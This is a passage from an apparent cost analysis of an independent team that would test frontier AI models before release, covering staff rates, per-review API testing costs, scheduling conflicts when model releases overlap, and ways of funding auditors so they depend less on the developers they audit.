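The total is about eleven times $250,000 a year, the top of the usual range for NSF computing grants. More than a third of it is overhead, which pays for buildings and administration. If a funder limited overhead to 15%, it would pay $2.09 million, and the university would have to cover the difference from other sources.

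Without the testing budget, the team costs about $317,000 per person. One rough check is an order to the Software Engineering Institute, which the government contracts database HigherGov lists as worth up to $6.2 million, with an average of seven staff. That sum would pay seven people at the assumed rate for 2.8 years, so the rate is about right if the order lasts around three years.

The next table varies the API cost of each review. The middle column keeps the number of reviews at nine, and the last column keeps the budget at $2.81 million.

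| Testing cost per review | Yearly cost of nine reviews | Complete reviews on the original budget |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000, with the small hacking test | $2.63 million | 9 |
| $20,000, as budgeted | $2.81 million | 9 |
| $60,000, three times as much | $3.37 million | 3 |
| $200,000, ten times as much | $5.32 million | 0 |

The staff have no time to do more reviews when tests are cheaper, and more expensive tests quickly use up the budget. At $60,000 per review, the team could complete six reviews a year instead of three by leaving one engineer's post empty and spending the $208,000 in salary and benefits on API fees. A funder should therefore let the team move money between staff and testing during the year.

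Nine reviews a year would cover every major release from one developer at Anthropic's recent pace, but only if the releases were evenly spaced. The testing for each review takes eight person-weeks, or four people for a ten-day window. Two models in the same fortnight would need 16 person-weeks, and seven testers have only 14. Such an overlap could easily happen, since Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026. If the team got a model for only three days, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra, all seven testers would have about half the person-weeks they needed.

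The team would cost about $2.5 million even in a year when no developer gave it a model. A sponsor would have to pay to keep it ready, much as the Department of Defense supports a permanent institute at Carnegie Mellon. Charging developers $312,000 per review would bring in money only when there was work, and would give the team a reason to please its customers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.
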